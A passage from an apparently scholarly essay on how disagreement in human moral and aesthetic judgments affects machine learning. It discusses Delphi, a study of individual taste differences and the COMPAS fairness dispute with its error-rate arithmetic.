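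Forbes and colleagues then multiplied expected agreement by the judgment, which runs from −2 for very bad to 2 for very good. An act that everybody thinks very bad scores −8. An act that one judge calls very bad but expects only about half of people to condemn scores −4 (−2 × 2), and so does an act that everybody thinks merely bad (−1 × 4). A clear case of mild wrongdoing can therefore get the same score as an act that divides people. Forbes and colleagues warn that they made the graph only as an illustration and that the arithmetic abuses ordinal scales, whose steps need not be equal. The warning applies to any system that keeps only one number per act.

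The collection also shows how agreement depends on the length of a description. For "Punching someone", the only rule needed is that it is unacceptable to injure a person. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", that rule still applies, but so do the rules that people should not steal, that it is bad to betray a friend and that it is OK to want revenge. Each rule might win wide agreement, but together they do not determine whether this punch was wrong, because the list does not specify how to combine them.

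### When judges see how others voted

Some of those situations came from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and readers give verdicts on who was at fault. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) selected 135 dilemmas from the forum, which had attracted 54,827 verdicts. They measured controversy as the share of verdicts on the less popular side, from 0 to 0.5. They also used a language model to classify the comments as certain or uncertain, which gave them a measure of *group certainty* for each side.

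When fewer than about 30 percent of readers took the minority side, the majority was usually more certain. Nearer to an even split, either side could be more certain. This fits the idea that people are confident about clear cases and unsure about borderline ones, although the 135 dilemmas are not a typical sample, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra controversial ones. They also counted "everyone is at fault" as a verdict against the person who posted, so two readers who disagreed completely about the other party could appear to agree.

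In the experiment, 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating, then answered again after seeing information about the forum's verdicts or, in the control group, doing an unrelated task. One group saw how many readers agreed and disagreed with them, another saw how certain each side was, and a third saw both. No group saw anybody's reasons. Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if the participant kept the verdict and became more confident.

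| What participants saw | Judgments weakened | Judgments strengthened, where confidence could still rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How many agreed and disagreed | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The control group helps show whether judges of contested words have steady views. Only 5.3 percent of its judgments weakened, including cases where the verdict stayed the same. Abercrombie and colleagues found much more inconsistency in language tasks, 25 percent, but the control participants answered twice in one sitting and probably remembered their first answers. At least within a few minutes, people rarely reverse a verdict on a quarrel for no reason.

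Telling participants how others voted tripled the rate at which they wavered. The more readers disagreed with a participant, the more likely that participant was to waver. Participants in the minority wavered less often when their own side was at least as certain as the majority. Chen and colleagues say that confident allies can help a minority resist pressure but can also protect a mistaken judgment from correction. The forum's tally cannot establish whether a given judgment was mistaken.

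So how people label a quarrel depends partly on what they know about other people's labels. The effect is modest, since about 84 percent of judgments stayed the same or strengthened when participants saw the split. But readers of a public forum can see earlier comments before they write their own, which may partly explain some of the lopsided tallies. A developer who wants to know how far people agree needs labels that people gave separately.

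### Delphi's single answer

In *Delphi* (October 2021), Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented a model that would give a moral judgment on almost any everyday act. They took a language model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on about 1.7 million moral judgments compiled from existing collections, including Social Chemistry 101. Anyone could type a situation into a website and get back a short verdict such as "It's wrong" or "It's okay". Crowdworkers who checked the model's answers to test questions accepted more than 92 percent of them.

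Delphi could often take account of an added circumstance. It condemned killing a bear, approved of killing a bear to save one's child, and condemned killing a bear to please one's child. But users soon got it to approve of genocide if it made everybody happy. Genocide is as clear a paradigm case of wrongdoing as exists, and hardly any human judge would make that mistake. The model may have learned that a clause about good consequences tends to excuse an act, without learning how limited that excuse is.

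We cannot infer from Delphi's 92 percent score how well it handled disputed questions. If 85 percent of a test consisted of paradigm cases, a model that got all of these right and flipped a coin on the rest would score 92.5 percent on average. Delphi also gave a single verdict on questions that divide people evenly, with no sign that half of the judges would have disagreed. Reporting that "most people in our sample would call this wrong" would not have required a better model, only different wording and a record of how the judges split.

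Zeerak Talat and colleagues made a related criticism in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argued that pooling crowdworkers' answers records common opinion, and that a system that outputs "It's wrong" presents that opinion as a moral judgment, whatever its makers intend. Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi describes how people judge and is a research prototype that nobody should use for moral advice. In the terms used for the rent increase, they took the target to be the majority verdict of a particular public, while the critics objected that the website's wording suggested the best-justified use of "wrong". Both could be correct, since the description of the training was accurate but the output omitted it.

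The 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, explicitly states the narrower aim of predicting the moral judgments of people in the United States, and acknowledges Delphi's biases and limited awareness of other cultures. Jiang and colleagues base the project on a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, which starts with the judgments of competent people and looks for principles that explain them. In the same spirit, they also experiment with combining the trained model with explicit moral rules.

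Rawls was more selective about his data. He wanted stable judgments, by which he meant that competent judges at other times and places had reached the same verdict on similar cases, so he was asking for something close to paradigm cases. Delphi's training data mixed such cases with contested ones without marking which were which, so the model had no way to treat them differently.

### Agreement that comes from the wording

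Training only on the agreed cases may not repair this, since the wording of some cases makes them look agreed. Forbes and colleagues wanted rules of thumb that were neither too vague nor too specific. They offered "It is rude be selfish" as an example of a rule that generalizes well, and thought a rule about sharing your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother too narrow. Nearly everyone will accept the general rule, since calling someone selfish is already a criticism. A model that learns this rule learns that *rude* and *selfish* go together, but not whether keeping the whole bowl for yourself is selfish, which a judge would have to decide.

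"Betray", "steal" and "murder" work in the same way. "Is it wrong to steal songs?" will get more agreement than "Is it wrong to copy a friend's songs?", because "steal" already implies that the act is wrong. Developers can check for this by having judges label both versions. If agreement drops without the condemning word, part of the agreement came from the wording.

Short descriptions hide disagreement in a different way. People who read "Punching someone" have to imagine the rest, and most will probably imagine an unprovoked attack. Their agreement is real, but it is about the case they imagined. A developer can test for this by adding facts one at a time and seeing how the label distribution changes. In the theft case, adding the ashes should divide people, while adding that the clock radio was black should not. Agreement that survives many such additions is better evidence of a paradigm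 case than agreement about the short description alone.

Neither check would solve the problem completely. If Alicke is right, even neutral wording such as "she feared for her life" can lead judges to disagree about whether she did. They may need a fuller account of the evidence, but that would give them more to dispute.

### What agreed cases can teach

If a good number of agreed cases remain after the developer has removed the loaded words and filled in the facts, a machine can learn from them which considerations count and in which direction. For instance, injury makes an act worse, and provocation makes it less bad. It is harder to say how far these cases settle how much weight each consideration has against the other.

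Suppose two judges each call an act wrong when its injury score exceeds *r* times its provocation score, where a higher *r* means that provocation excuses more. One judge has an *r* of 0.5 and the other an *r* of 1. The scores in the table are invented.

| Act | Injury | Provocation | Judge with *r* = 0.5 | Judge with *r* = 1 | Wrong whenever *r* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbing a stranger for his wallet | 9 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Anything |
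| Killing a man over an insult | 10 | 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Below 5 |
| Pushing away an attacker | 1 | 8 | Not wrong | Not wrong | Below 0.125 |
| Punching a friend who stole from you | 3 | 4 | Wrong | Not wrong | Below 0.75 |

The stabbing gives no information about *r*, since there is no provocation to weigh. Everyone condemns the killing and excuses the push, so *r* must lie between 0.125 and 5. The punch is contested because one judge's *r* is below 0.75 and the other's is above it.

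More agreed cases would narrow the range further, but only to between 0.5 and 1. In this model, people agree about an act exactly when its cut-off falls outside the range of *r* that they actually hold, so agreed cases can't distinguish between values inside that range. Any value between 0.5 and 1 fits every paradigm case but mispredicts some judge's verdict on the punch.

Agreed cases are therefore more useful than Gallie allowed. The saintly characters he complained about are like the stabbing, where there are no conflicting considerations to weigh. Cases that people agree on despite such conflict, like the killing over an insult, mark where reasonable dispute stops. Some of the 24 cards were of this kind, since they included provocation and duress. A model trained on enough of them could give firm verdicts outside the range of reasonable dispute and report that people disagree inside it,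 which Delphi did not do. To predict what a particular judge will say about the punch, the model would also need that judge's verdicts on contested cases.

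## Faces and paintings: whether judges weigh the same features differently

The two judges who disagreed about the punch differed only over how much provocation excuses it, the kind of difference Gallie's condition III allows. But people could differ in other ways. A third judge might think provocation makes a punch worse, because the puncher let anger take over. A fourth might react to each case separately, without giving any feature a consistent weight.

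Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested which of these patterns fits real judges. The study used ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes, so it is about taste and not morality. Art was one of Gallie's examples, but he was interested in disputes over what counts as art, while these judges only rated how good the pictures looked.

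### How much of taste is private?

Psychologists had already measured how much people share their tastes. When nearly everybody likes some pictures more than others, the difference reflects shared taste. When a judge likes a picture more than its popularity and the judge's usual generosity would predict, the excess reflects private taste. Hönekopp's *beholder index* is the variance due to private taste divided by the total variance due to private and shared taste. It is 0 when everyone's taste is the same and 1 when people share no taste.

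Judges have to rate everything twice, since otherwise random clicking would look like unusual taste. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated the gender of unfamiliar faces. Each judge's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 and the ratings of different judges at 0.79, which left little room for personal opinion. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so judges had fairly steady views about who looked dominant, but those views often differed from one judge to another.

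According to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Hönekopp found that people shared only about half of their stable taste in attractive faces, though the figure depended considerably on how much the faces differed. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, 95 women rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces. Higashi puts the private share of taste in that study at about 40 percent for the faces and 75 percent for the paintings.

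The index doesn't show how judges' private tastes differ. Suppose people rate paintings only by how realistic they are, and the weight they give to realism averages 1, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The index is then 0.5. If half the judges have a weight of 0 and the other half a weight of 2, nobody dislikes realism. If the weights instead follow a bell curve, 16 percent of judges have a negative weight, meaning they prefer less realistic paintings.

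### Four models of a judge

Higashi's models represent each picture by its position on eight features, which are the same for all judges. The models learn the features from the data, so nobody has to choose features such as realism in advance. Four more numbers describe each judge, and a neural network estimates them from a few of that judge's verdicts. The models differ in what those four numbers can change. In the table, *f* is a picture's position on a feature, *w* is the population's weight on that feature, *m*, *c* and *u* are a judge's own adjustments, and the sum runs over the eight features.

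| Model | How judges may differ | Predicted rating, leaving out a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Not at all | Σ *w f* |
| Reweighting | A feature can matter more or less to a judge, but always counts in the same direction | Σ *m w f*, with every *m* above 0 |
| Reversal | A feature that attracts most people can put a judge off | Σ (*w* + *c*) *f* |
| Offset | A judge can also like or dislike one picture for reasons that no feature captures | Σ (*w* + *c*) *f* + *u* |

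Each model can fit any pattern that the one above it can, so a more flexible model always fits the training judges at least as well, whatever people are like. Higashi therefore tested the models on judges who had not appeared in training. The network estimated a new judge's four numbers from some of the judge's verdicts, and the model predicted the others. Extra flexibility helps in this test only if new judges differ in the way it allows. If nobody reverses a feature, the reversal model will not predict better, and it may predict worse by fitting a reversed preference to chance variation in a few verdicts. When predictions stop improving at the reweighting model, the data probably support only reweighting.

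The inference isn't certain, because the models learn their own features. The reweighting model could learn realism as two features, one that people like and one that they dislike, and imitate a reversed judge by giving the second more weight. Higashi found that the reweighting model for paintings gave a reversed preference to 16 percent of judges. A separate test, the *sign check*, calculates each judge's weights directly from that judge's own ratings and compares their direction with the population's.

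### Faces, paintings and jokes

The next table gives the correlation between the predictions and the judge's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The "population average" column uses other people's average ratings as the prediction.

| What judges rated | Judges | Ratings used per judge | Population average | Reweighting | Added by reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (London Set) | 2,501 | 20 | 0.590 | 0.622 | +0.001 |
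| Faces (SCUT) | 60 | 500 | 0.777 | 0.778 | +0.006 |
| Photographs (EVA) | 175 | 100 | 0.425 | 0.443 | +0.020 |
| Photographs (AADB) | 55 | 100 | 0.476 | 0.497 | +0.003 |
| Artworks (LAPIS) | 551 | 100 | 0.436 | 0.554 | +0.021 |
| Some of the same artworks, rated mostly by students | 129 | 100 | 0.478 | 0.501 | +0.007 |
| Jokes (Jester) | 10,849 | 20 | 0.341 | 0.381 | +0.004 |

For faces, reweighting was enough. In the sign check, only 1.6 percent of judges in the London Set had weights that as a whole opposed the population's, and none of the 60 people who had each rated 5,500 faces did. Reweighting was also enough when 1,682 people arranged faces on a screen so that those with similar personalities were close together. But in a version of that experiment with only white faces, the reversal model did better by 0.018, and Higashi could not identify why.

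The offset model best predicted ratings of the London faces it had trained on. On unfamiliar faces its correlation fell to 0.203, compared with 0.441 for reweighting, because what it had learned about individual faces did not carry over to new ones. Higashi ran this model only on faces, so the results don't show how much taste in paintings is specific to individual works.

For paintings, the reversal model did consistently better than reweighting. Judges differed most along a direction that runs from abstract works to figurative ones, which depict recognizable things. Most people leaned towards the figurative end, but 28 percent leaned the other way. The weights formed a single hump whose spread was about 1.6 times its average. A bell curve of that shape puts 27 percent of people below zero, so the 28 percent were one end of a continuous range of tastes rather than a separate group. Higashi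 checked this reading by simulating judges. A continuous spread of weights reproduced the reversal model's advantage, but a population in which 10 percent were simply reversed did not.

The 28 percent figure ranged from 24 to 30 percent when Higashi used other software to describe the images, and by a simpler count, 17 percent of the judges preferred abstract works. The figure also depends on who is judging. The LAPIS judges were mostly Europeans who had answered an open call. When 129 people, most of them university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same works, only 7 percent preferred abstract art. Among them, 3.1 percent had weights that as a whole opposed the population's, compared with 9.6 percent in LAPIS. The two groups differed in culture, age, recruitment and rating scale, so it is unclear which of these mattered. The 129 also rated clothes and landscapes, and those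 who opposed the majority on paintings were no more likely than the rest to oppose it on either of these.

People agreed least about jokes, yet allowing reversals added almost nothing. People can therefore agree very little without weighing the same features in opposite directions. The evidence is weaker here, though, because each person had rated too few jokes to check the signs reliably.

These results all come from reanalyzing existing data, and Higashi chose the four models after looking at the first dataset. The second group of art judges is a useful check on the interpretation, but it is only one more group.

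### Ten to twenty verdicts

Higashi concludes that 10 to 20 judgments are enough to recover a person's pattern. For paintings, 20 ratings gave about three-quarters as much improvement from reweighting as 100 ratings did, but only half as much further improvement from reversal. Detecting that someone likes a feature others dislike takes more ratings than detecting that they care about it less. For photographs, the models beat the average with 100 ratings but not with 20.

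A model that recovers a pattern in people's judgments can still get many individual verdicts wrong. Higashi tested predictions of which picture a given judge would prefer from pairs that the population rated almost equally. The reversal model was right 59 percent of the time for the London faces and 63 percent for paintings, where guessing would give 50. On 1,000 questions about which of three faces was the odd one out, a reweighting model given about 130 of a person's other answers predicted that person's choice 64.2 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for the majority vote of about 23 other people.

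### What each shape leaves to learn

Suppose average ratings rise by one point with each step towards realism, but one judge's ratings rise by only half a point. A machine that has learned the average will rank the paintings correctly for that judge but exaggerate the gaps between them. This error matters more when several features conflict, as speed and direction do in Gallie's championship, because the verdict then depends on how much weight the judge gives each feature.

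For a judge whose ratings fall by half a point with each step up in realism, the average puts every pair of paintings in the wrong order, so the machine would do better by guessing. More data from other people will not fix this, because the machine needs some of the judge's own verdicts. Such a reversal also strains Gallie's account, because it is less clear that two people prize the same achievement if one of them counts realism against a painting.

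If judges differ picture by picture, a machine can memorize their past verdicts but has no basis for predicting the next. Verdicts from judges who are merely inconsistent look much the same. Higashi also analysed 55 people's ratings of smells, and 68 percent of the variance came from differences that neither the judge's average nor the smell's average explained. Those differences correlated at only 0.31 when people rated the same smell again, and no model beat the average, so the 68 percent alone is not good evidence that people have strong personal tastes in smells.

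A model trained only on the students' ratings improved predictions for the LAPIS judges once it had 50 of their ratings. It seems a machine can learn the features from one group and then needs to learn only the weights for another. The four numbers that described each judge barely predicted the judge's age, sex or race. In LAPIS they predicted a liking for abstract art very well but did not predict age at all. A method like NUTMEG, which relies on demographic groups, would miss most of the differences between these judges.

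### Do moral weights ever change sign?

People who disagree about justice usually think the other side is wrong, but people who dislike abstract art rarely think that of its admirers. So we can't assume that the results for paintings apply to moral verdicts. It is easy to imagine moral judges weighing the same feature in opposite directions, since one person may admire an official for obeying an order while another thinks less of him for it.

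The available data on moral judgment cover only part of the question. *A variance component analysis of the moral circle* reports how much moral concern 836 people in four countries felt for humans, animals and other targets. The target, the judge and the combination of the two each explained a substantial share of the variance, so moral concern is partly shared and partly private. But this study, too, measures only the size of each part, not whether judges weigh the same features differently.

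*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) describes how moral weights vary between people, using answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In the model, each respondent has their own weights on shared moral dimensions, drawn from a bell curve around their group's average. Because a bell curve has tails, the model allows some respondents to count against an option what most people count in its favor. But the model assumes this curve, so it would be there even if nobody's weights were reversed.

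*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* varied how many people were interested in doing something that would cause harm if enough people did it. Participants judged whether a man called John could do it at each of six numbers. For 55 percent of participants it was acceptable every time, and for 18 percent it was never acceptable. The other 27 percent changed their answers with the number, mostly at the point where harm would begin. If all of them had switched there, acceptance would have fallen from 82 to 55 percent. This is an extreme case of reweighting, since the number mattered a great deal to about a quarter of participants and apparently not at all to the rest. A machine that learned the average would treat the number as moderately important to everybody.

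Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes research and tools on reasoning, fitted a separate model to each person's moral verdicts, using 15 dimensions. For most people, about 8 dimensions were enough to predict verdicts on new scenarios, but which 8 varied by person. Clearer Thinking takes this to mean that people often rely on fundamentally different principles. That may be true, but if two dimensions usually go together, a model could include either one almost by chance, and the lists would exaggerate the differences between people.

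Morality may also differ from taste in who disagrees. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites studies in which people from different countries judged the same scenarios differently, and treats culture as one of the strongest influences on moral judgment. Higashi's art judges may show a similar pattern, since the students in Japan and China differed from the Europeans as a group. A direct test would run the four models on moral verdicts, perhaps ratings of how harmful a chatbot request is, which researchers already predict for individual judges. It would need well over 20 verdicts from each person, because the reversals in taste took the most judgments to detect.

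## The COMPAS risk score: two measures of fairness in conflict

Courts in the United States use a score called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In a public dispute about its fairness, both sides worked from the same records and said exactly what they were counting, so nobody had to infer which features they cared about, as researchers who study taste have to do from people's ratings. The score's maker, a company then called Northpointe, calculated it partly from a questionnaire that defendants answer when they arrive in jail. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

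### The same defendants, counted two ways

The dispute began in May 2016, when the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. An accompanying piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the scores to criminal records and counted people as having reoffended if they were arrested again within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

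| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |

ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 percent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent). These percentages are the *false positive rates*. The *false negative rate*, the share of reoffenders whom the tool failed to flag, was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

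Northpointe, since renamed equivant, started from the people COMPAS had flagged. Of these, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants reoffended, so a flag meant about the same risk in both groups. The share of flagged people who reoffend is the *positive predictive value*, and a tool has *predictive parity* when this value is equal across groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. ProPublica answered that the company was looking at the score from the viewpoint of its customers, the courts, and that things look very different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal.

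Critics found problems with the data, but these don't remove the disagreement. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the newsroom's file contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is a share within one outcome group. But if those rates stay the same, correcting the error lowers the predictive value, the share of all flagged defendants who reoffended, from 61 percent to about 52. Other critics thought a score of 5 was too low a cut-off for flagging defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap in error rates persisted at the higher cut-off they preferred.

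### Why both measures cannot come out equal

Chouldechova also showed that the clash was a matter of arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people and write

- *p* for the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend;
- PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend;
- FNR for the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag;
- FPR for the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags.

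There are *pN* reoffenders, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 0.6, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

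FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Group size cancels out. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 600 people, but 50 percent of one group reoffends and only 30 percent of the other does.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Correct flags (65 percent of reoffenders) | 195 | 117 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct) | 130 | 78 |
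| Do not reoffend | 300 | 420 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

The tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate from 43 to 19 percent and keep the PPV at 0.6 only by letting that group's false negative rate rise from 35 to 72 percent. The tool would then miss nearly three-quarters of reoffenders in the first group and about a third in the second.

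In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. The actual figures give false positive rates of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants, matching what ProPublica found. The first factor, which depends only on the base rates, would by itself make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. So the base rates forced some imbalance on any tool with predictive parity, but not necessarily one of this size.

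Chouldechova shows how the imbalance can affect punishment by considering a simple policy that gives every flagged defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average penalties is then the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds ten months, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts.

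### When the conflict disappears

If the base rates are equal, the first factor in the formula is the same for both groups, and a tool can match the groups on every measure. The conflict also disappears if the tool predicts perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that these are the only two exceptions for scores expressed as probabilities. They required that a score mean the same probability of reoffending in both groups, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

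A simple flag allows one further exception. If every flagged person reoffends, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the tool can miss the same share of reoffenders in each. But an unflagged person's risk then depends on their group. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and an FNR of 0.35, 26 percent of the unflagged people in the first group would reoffend and 13 percent in the second, which breaks the first condition of Kleinberg and colleagues.

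The proof doesn't assume that a computer produced the scores, so a court officer who estimates risks by hand faces the same conflict.

The base rates may be misleading, because COMPAS and ProPublica both used arrests as a proxy for crimes. Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and the police arrest 80 percent of the offenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The recorded base rates are then 0.4 and 0.3, so the two measures conflict in the arrest data even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Equal results on either measure would also show equality only for arrests, not necessarily for crimes.

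### Measuring what nobody can observe

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) starts from this gap between arrests and crimes. Social scientists often study things they cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status, by inferring them from things they can, such as income. They call the unobservable thing a *construct* and the way they measure it an *operationalization*. Every operationalization rests on assumptions, so researchers test it before relying on it. One test is for *reliability*, which is whether a measure gives similar results when nothing has changed. A respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

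The other test is for *validity*, whether the measure captures the right thing. Income alone is not a valid measure of status, since it misses the wealth of an artist who is rich but earns little. COMPAS is likewise a doubtful measure of the risk of reoffending, because it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests. Validity also covers the consequences of using a measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that a score built on arrests can only make racist policing worse.

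Jacobs and Wallach then treat fairness as a construct like any other, except that it is *essentially contested*. People understand it in several ways, which depend on the context and sometimes conflict. Predictive parity operationalizes the idea that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and equal error rates operationalize the idea that both groups should bear comparable mistakes. Each measure could be valid for its own idea and invalid for the other's. In Jacobs and Wallach's view, ProPublica and Northpointe were disagreeing about values, and arguing in mathematics kept out the people the scores affected most. Their approach requires developers to say which understanding of fairness they are measuring, but doesn't require everyone to agree on one first.

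This use of Gallie's term is looser than his own, because he required an exemplar that all sides accept, and it is unclear what that would be here. In other ways the dispute fits his account better than most collections of labels do, since each side knew the other's criterion and argued against it. The formula proves that two rules conflict, but it is not evidence that fairness is contested, because it doesn't prove that both are rules of fairness. Someone who thinks that one of them has nothing to do with fairness can accept the whole derivation and see no dilemma.

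Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, also call fairness essentially contested, but they attribute more of the dispute to different fields using the word to mean different things. A lawyer may call a decision fair if the person affected could examine and challenge it. Discrimination law also distinguishes treating people differently because of race from applying a neutral policy that harms one race more. A mathematician may call a division of a cake fair if nobody would rather have someone else's slice. Mulligan and colleagues think the COMPAS debate grew bitter partly because it was unclear how each side was assessing fairness. They offer questions to make these differences explicit, such as what a given idea of fairness is for, whom it should protect and who could violate it.

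Clearer language would not have ended the COMPAS dispute, though. If both sides replaced "fair" with "has equal error rates" or "has predictive parity", they would agree on every figure in the table. But as with Ana's and Ben's pay, there would still be a decision to make, because the courts have to decide whether to use the score and the two sides would give them opposite advice.

### One right measure for each decision

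Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, think a developer can often justify choosing one measure. They start with the purpose of the concept of fairness, which they take to be guiding how people deal with one another so as to promote harmony and trust. They then pick the conception of fairness that best serves this purpose in the particular setting, and derive the measure from it.

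One of their examples is a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. They adopt Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, requiring the bank to approve both groups at equal rates could leave the poorer group worse off, because many of its members received loans they could not repay. Such a loan is a false positive, and it harms the borrower more than any other outcome. The bank should therefore equalize false positive rates or, better still, choose whichever rule leaves the poorer group best off. In medical diagnosis, the most harmful error may be a missed illness, so false negatives would matter most.

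The other example, from Baumann and Loi, is car insurance. If people who run similar risks should share the cost of bad luck, then people who pay the same premium should have the same expected damages. This is close to Northpointe's measure. If people with different risks should also share the cost, as they often do in health insurance, premiums should not depend on individual risk.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp do not apply the method to COMPAS, but it would probably favour ProPublica's measure when being flagged as high-risk keeps someone in jail before trial. Chouldechova mentions a tool for the federal courts in which a high score is meant to get people help staying out of trouble. False negatives might matter more there, because people who would reoffend but get low scores miss out on that help. The question of which measure is fair may therefore have a definite answer only for a particular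 use of a score.

The weak point is the choice of a conception of justice. A crime victim might argue that the worst-off person is the next victim of someone the tool failed to flag, and Rawls's principle does not settle whether a bail decision should count that person. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that rival conceptions can lead to different measures even within insurance, and that choosing between them will remain difficult. They advise publishing the chosen conception and the reasons for it. This makes the choice of measure less arbitrary, but people who disagree about justice would still disagree about which conception to choose.

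### No measure is enough

Mulligan and colleagues doubt that satisfying any formula is enough to make a model fair. Suppose a model accepts 80 percent of men after weighing their qualifications. To give women the same acceptance rate, the developer has the model accept each woman at random with 80 percent probability. The rates now match, but women's qualifications no longer count. Mulligan and colleagues conclude that such formulas are better for detecting particular kinds of unfairness than for defining fairness. Jacobs and Wallach add that these measures cover only one system's outputs and so leave out much of what philosophers and lawyers mean by justice, including remedies for past wrongs.

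However, a detector of unfairness can't be infallible. If every unequal error rate and every failure of predictive parity proved that a tool was unfair, every imperfect tool would be unfair whenever base rates differed, and so would every human decision-maker. Mulligan and colleagues accept that any interesting application must violate some of the criteria, so someone has to judge which violations matter in a given case. A model trained to satisfy one criterion will not have learned to make that judgment.

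### Asking the public

If experts cannot agree on a measure, a developer might ask the public to choose, but people's answers depend on how the researcher describes the measures. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, in a 2025 paper, cite work by Binns and colleagues in which members of the public interpreted the same measure differently depending on the explanation they received. The COMPAS table, for example, supports two accurate descriptions. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool flagged 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants. Among people the tool flagged, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Someone who reads only one of these descriptions may well endorse the measure it suggests.

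People may also object to leaving the matter to a formula. Mulligan and colleagues report a finding by Lee and Baykal that people may prefer a division they negotiated to one a program calculated to be optimally fair. Either people are bad at expressing what they want in numbers, or having a say is part of what they mean by fair treatment.

It would be better to ask people to choose between tools than to ask them which measure is fair. Suppose tool A is the one worked out above, with a PPV of 60 percent in both groups and false positive rates of 43 and 19 percent. Tool B has the same false negative rate but PPVs of 65 and 50 percent, which gives false positive rates of 35 and 28 percent. Someone who prefers B accepts a 15-point gap in PPV to cut the gap in false positive rates by nearly 18 points. If that person weighs the two gaps at a constant rate, a point of the false positive gap counts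 at least 0.85 times as much as a point of the PPV gap. Further choices would narrow the range of possible weights, as they did for the supporters in Gallie's championship, and a model could then predict which tool each person would accept.

### Specifying fairness before measuring it

Truong and her co-authors want developers to spell out the disagreement earlier. In Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, a definition of unfairness has three parts: the harm or benefit at stake, the *morally arbitrary* factors that must not affect who gets it, and the *morally decisive* factors that can justify a difference. A system is fair if people who are alike in the decisive factors face the same spread of harms and benefits, whatever their arbitrary factors. In symbols,

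*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s*′, *d*),

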